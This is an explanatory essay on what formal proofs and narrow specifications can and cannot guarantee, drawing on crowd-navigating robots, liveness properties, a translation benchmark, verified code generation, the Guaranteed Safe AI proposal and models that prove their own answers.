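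Suppose the planner assumes that people may walk at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction. After one second, each person could be anywhere in a circle of 8 m². If people stand at random, averaging one per 5 m², about 20% of the floor lies outside every circle. After two seconds, the circles have grown to 32 m² and only about 0.2% of the floor is certain to be free, so a planner that accepts only such floor has almost nowhere to go.

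Better predictions would shrink the circles, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows each person's path exactly. For example, three people walking side by side might leave 40 cm free on each side of a corridor, while the robot needs 60 cm. Real people would move closer together to let it through, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this.

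Trautman therefore built a planner that predicts how people and the robot will make room for each other. He compared it with other planners over 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so excessive caution did not make the robot safer. Evasive manoeuvres can be dangerous, and in one run a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

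Robots also slow down at crowd densities well below those that make them freeze. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance fell by a factor of three at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots stopped completely only at 0.55 or above.

A cooperative planner is more useful but harder to prove safe. The proof would have to assume that people make room, and someone looking at a phone may not.

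### What a liveness property repairs

A robot can avoid collisions by staying parked. An engineer can rule this out by also requiring it to reach its goal eventually. This requirement is much harder to prove, because the robot can't always meet it alone. If a crowd never leaves a doorway, no controller can get the robot through without touching anyone. The proof therefore needs another assumption, for example that the doorway will at some point be clear for ten seconds. The requirement also sets no limit on how long the robot takes, unless the engineer adds a deadline.

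Some liveness properties also have trivial solutions. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station, written □◇ at_charger in temporal logic. A robot that never leaves the charger satisfies this requirement. They suggest combining such requirements with an ordinary reward, here for collecting and organising objects, so that the robot has an incentive to leave.

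*Filtering for Liveness* (van Wijk, Ong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem for a drone that can determine its position only in certain places. In the paper's example, the drone flies along a line at a speed of up to 1. It can determine its position between 0 and π, between 2π and 3π, and between 4π and 5π, and whenever it leaves one of these stretches, it must return to one of them within π units of time. Its goal is at 4.5π. An ordinary barrier-function filter would keep the drone in the stretch where it starts, which satisfies the requirement forever but prevents the drone from reaching its goal.

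The filter lets the drone leave as long as a backup controller can still bring it back in time. If the drone flies 1 unit into a gap and hovers there, it needs 1 unit of time to return, so the backup must take over about 2.14 units after the drone left. If the drone flies on at full speed instead, it crosses the gap in exactly π units and may continue.

Van Wijk and colleagues call this requirement a form of liveness, but its deadline makes it a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition. The filter allows the drone to travel to its goal but doesn't guarantee that it gets there, which still depends on the ordinary controller.

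Learning to satisfy a liveness property is difficult too. Manganaris and colleagues cite a proof that, for all but the simplest temporal-logic objectives, no learning algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance after a finite number of trials. For example, if a door jams and traps the robot once in a million passages, a robot that uses the door forever will almost certainly get trapped, but a few thousand trials would probably not reveal the danger.

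### Fluency and adequacy

Suppose a hospital has the sentence "The patient should not take this drug" translated into German and receives "Der Patient sollte dieses Medikament einnehmen". The German is fluent and grammatical, but it recommends the drug. The correct translation differs only by the word "nicht", and any reasonable grammar of German accepts both.

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, how well a translation reads in its own language, from adequacy, how well it conveys the meaning of the source. Only adequacy depends on how the output relates to the source text.

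An engineer could add a rule that a negative sentence must have a negative translation. This would catch the missing "nicht", but it would also reject "Der Patient sollte dieses Medikament meiden" ("should avoid this drug"), an acceptable translation. The rule would accept "Der Patient muss dieses Medikament nicht einnehmen", which looks like "must not take this drug" but means that the patient doesn't have to take it.

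A formal definition of adequacy would need an exact description of what every sentence means and a limit on how far a translation's meaning may differ from the source's. Grammatical Framework, described earlier, provides such descriptions for narrow subjects, because the people who write each grammar list the possible meanings as trees. Nobody has done this for unrestricted text.

The acceptable difference also depends on what the translation is for. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (Kayano and Sugawara, 2025) notes that translation scholars have criticised the idea of equivalence between texts since the late 1970s. Many scholars now judge a translation by how well it serves its purpose. Professional translators often receive a specification of the purpose, audience and tone, but it is written in ordinary language, so a verifier has nothing exact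 to check.

Kayano and Sugawara tested how such specifications affect translations of investor texts from 33 Japanese companies. Experts and users preferred the English translations that language models produced from a specification to the companies' official versions, which lost points mainly for style. But a conventional translation system with no specification scored better on an automatic quality measure. Proving that a system would score well on that measure would not have guaranteed the translations readers wanted.

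### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) write rules for individual texts, so they don't need a general definition. Their Last Translation Benchmark includes translating the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The rule for this sentence forbids "sestra", a word for a female nurse. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the word.

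Contributors submit a text, a correct translation, and one or more rules that describe particular failures. Up to ten systems translate the text, and a language model checks every translation against the rules. The human translation must pass, and all but two of the ten systems must fail. Another contributor then checks that the example is fair and the errors matter. The first version contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, with an average of 1.8 rules each.

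The table shows results for a subset of 911 difficult texts. The language model Gemma 4 first checked the translations against the rules, then separately scored their general quality without being given the rules.

| Translator | Translations that pass every rule | General quality score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.1% | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4% | 87.2 |
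| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7% | 80.4 |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.9 |

Without the rules, Gemma 4 preferred three of the machine translators to the humans. Five other language models also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro above the humans. People noticed more, but seeing the rules changed their scores too. In a smaller test, 22 people who knew both languages gave the human translations an average of 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0 before seeing the rules, and 90.8 and 68.1 afterwards. At first, they had either overlooked some of the errors or considered them unimportant.

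Language models can often avoid an error if their instructions warn about it. When Zouhar and colleagues included the rules in the instructions, the average pass rate of several models rose from 7.2% to 89.8%. When the models had to write their own rules first, it reached only 12.9%. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in identifying what could go wrong with a particular text, which anyone writing a specification also has to do.

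The rules are narrow. A translator could say that the two nurses share the women's record and still satisfy the rule about "sestra". Similarly, if the only rule for translating "The file could not be saved. Please try again" into German is that the result must have fewer than 20 characters, "Gespeichert." passes, although it means "Saved."

Zouhar and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test and say that its rules don't cover every aspect of quality. Because they selected texts that most systems fail, the pass rates don't show how often the systems make mistakes in ordinary use. The checks can also be wrong. Between 90.0% and 99.9% of the human translations passed, depending on which language model did the checking.

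### Can narrow properties add up to correctness?

For some tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers, a few properties are enough to define correctness. If the output only had to be in ascending order, a program could return an empty list, and if it only had to contain the same numbers as the input, equally often, the program could return the input unchanged. Only one output meets both requirements, so proving that a program always meets both proves it fully correct.

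Proofs about the same system combine easily. If one shows that a robot never collides and another that it never falls, the robot does neither, as long as the premises of both proofs hold. Statistical guarantees become weaker when combined. For example, if a robot must satisfy 20 properties, and tests show with 99% confidence for each that the robot violates it in at most 0.1% of runs, we can be only 80% confident that at most 2% of runs violate any of the properties, unless we know more about how the failures and the tests are related.

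Proofs that two components each prevent one kind of mistake don't by themselves prove that the whole system avoids both. A filter that prevents collisions may trigger a sudden stop that would make a walking robot fall, while one that prevents falls would block the same stop. The engineer needs a single controller that prevents both collisions and falls, and there may be states in which no controller can.

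The specified properties can also conflict with each other. The human translation of the file message was "Nicht gespeichert" ("Not saved"), which meets the length limit but leaves out the request to try again. A proof can't show which requirement should take priority.

The largest difficulty is knowing when the list of properties is complete. For sorting, mathematicians can define the right answer and then check that the properties allow no other answer. For translation, the list would have to exclude every wrong translation of every text. The benchmark's 3,456 examples already have about 6,200 rules, and each rule applies to only one text.

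Even specifications for small programs can leave gaps. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, the benchmark's three verification languages.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the specifications that a language model had translated between these languages and found a handful with trivial solutions. This happened either because the model dropped conditions in translation or because the people who wrote the originals left out some of what they wanted. A program could provably meet such a specification and still not match its description.

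A reasonable specification can leave a lot open. One task in the benchmark requires a program to add two binary numbers, written as lists of digits with the lowest digit first. The result must contain only zeros and ones and have the right value, so the sum of 1 and 1 can be either "0, 1" or "0, 1" followed by a thousand zeros. Whether the extra zeros matter depends on the software that uses the result.

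A specification whose assumptions contradict each other is worse, because no input meets them, so every program satisfies it. Engineers can catch some of these faults by testing a specification against deliberately useless systems, such as a robot that stays parked or a program that returns an empty list. If a useless system passes, the specification is missing a requirement, though it may still be incomplete even if they all fail.

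### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach: specifying which effects on the world are acceptable instead of listing individual mistakes. The approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to prove that the system meets the specification in the world model.

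For a hospital robot, the specification might limit the chance that the robot injures anyone in any way. That would include injuries caused by the robot tipping over while braking with a tall load, which the proof about stopping distances didn't cover. But the world model would have to include the load, the robot's balance and the people nearby.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that this approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather researchers identify the dangers and work on those directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that engineers have known the practical limits of verification for decades. He was extremely sceptical that verification would soon provide strong guarantees against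 major threats from AI.

A reader of the essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model certain to include everything people might do. The freezing robot has a simple version of this problem. It can safely rely on a model in which people may walk anywhere, but that leaves it no room to move, and a model narrow enough to let it move may leave out what someone actually does.

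One supporter, replying to Dickson's essay, agreed with most of his specific points and said that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of large obstacles. But he expected that within a decade adversaries would be much more powerful and AI systems much better at mathematics. Bursuc and colleagues provide some support for the second expectation, since language models' success rate at verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Those programs came with specifications, however, so the result doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's criticism.

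*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) has since made the idea part of a wider research agenda. It includes "guaranteed safety by design" but says that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. It also proposes turning parts of what a system has learned into verified code. This would work for only some kinds of knowledge. In the paper's example, a physicist could write a program that steers a rocket but could not write down how she recognises her mother in a picture.

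*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a world model and a simpler symbolic version of it at the same time, so that a verifier can analyse what they have learned. The proposal builds on earlier methods that measure how much the simplified model differs from the original. It is still a research plan and has not been demonstrated on a robot that works among people.

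### Models that prove each answer

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that safety verification has fundamental limits that more computing power wouldn't remove. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A general limit doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems, such as the quadrotors described earlier, but the paper recommends verifying individual cases instead of trying to describe all valid behaviour in advance.

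In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train a model to give an answer together with a proof that it is correct, and a separate verifier checks the proof. The verifier must be sound on every input, meaning that no model can get a wrong answer accepted except with a very small probability. This doesn't require proving anything about the model's parameters.

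They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. Suppose the model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and gives the multipliers 1 and −1 as its proof. The verifier makes two checks:

1. It divides both numbers by 53 and finds no remainder, so 53 is a common divisor.
2. It calculates 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide this result, so no common divisor is larger than 53.

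If the model had answered 1, it would have passed the first check but failed the second, because every sum of whole-number multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53 and so can't equal 1.

A proof can also be a conversation, which computer scientists call an interactive proof. Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls, and someone else claims the balls are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and then asks whether they were swapped. If the balls look identical, the other person can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Interactive proofs let a verifier check some answers for which nobody knows a short written proof.

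The model can learn from examples of successful proofs or by trial and error, with a reward whenever the verifier accepts a proof. Training makes the model produce acceptable proofs more often, but the verifier's soundness doesn't depend on training. A model that never produces a proof meets the guarantee trivially, because none of its wrong answers are accepted. Users therefore also need to know how often the model succeeds, which statistical methods can estimate only for the kinds of input users expect.

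This approach suits tasks where the right answer can be defined exactly and checked quickly, such as solving equations, proving theorems in a formal language, or finding a route on a fixed map. Vericoding is closely related, because the language model supplies a proof with each program. For translation, someone would first have to define what counts as a right answer. For a robot, the verifier could check a plan against a model of the room before the robot moves, but the result would depend on how accurate that model is.

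### Where a narrow guarantee is enough

A guarantee can be useful without coming close to full correctness. Suppose robots in a warehouse injure ten people a year, nine of them in collisions. If a proof really rules out collisions, injuries fall to one a year, even if the robots deliver as many wrong parcels as before. The benefit disappears if the robots freeze so often that staff switch off the safeguard.

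Grammar is a less promising target. In the study of Arabic dialects mentioned earlier, removing every grammar error would leave nearly 95% of the marked errors, including all the mistranslations. It could also make the mistranslations harder to notice, because readers may take clumsy grammar as a warning that a translation is unreliable.

If wrong doses cause most of the harm from mistranslated instructions, a hospital would gain more from a guarantee about doses than from one about grammar. A program can check that every number and unit in the source also appears in the translation, and constrained decoding can enforce a version of this rule, so that "Take 5 mg" never becomes "Take 50 mg". Someone still has to check for a missing "not", which the rule doesn't cover.
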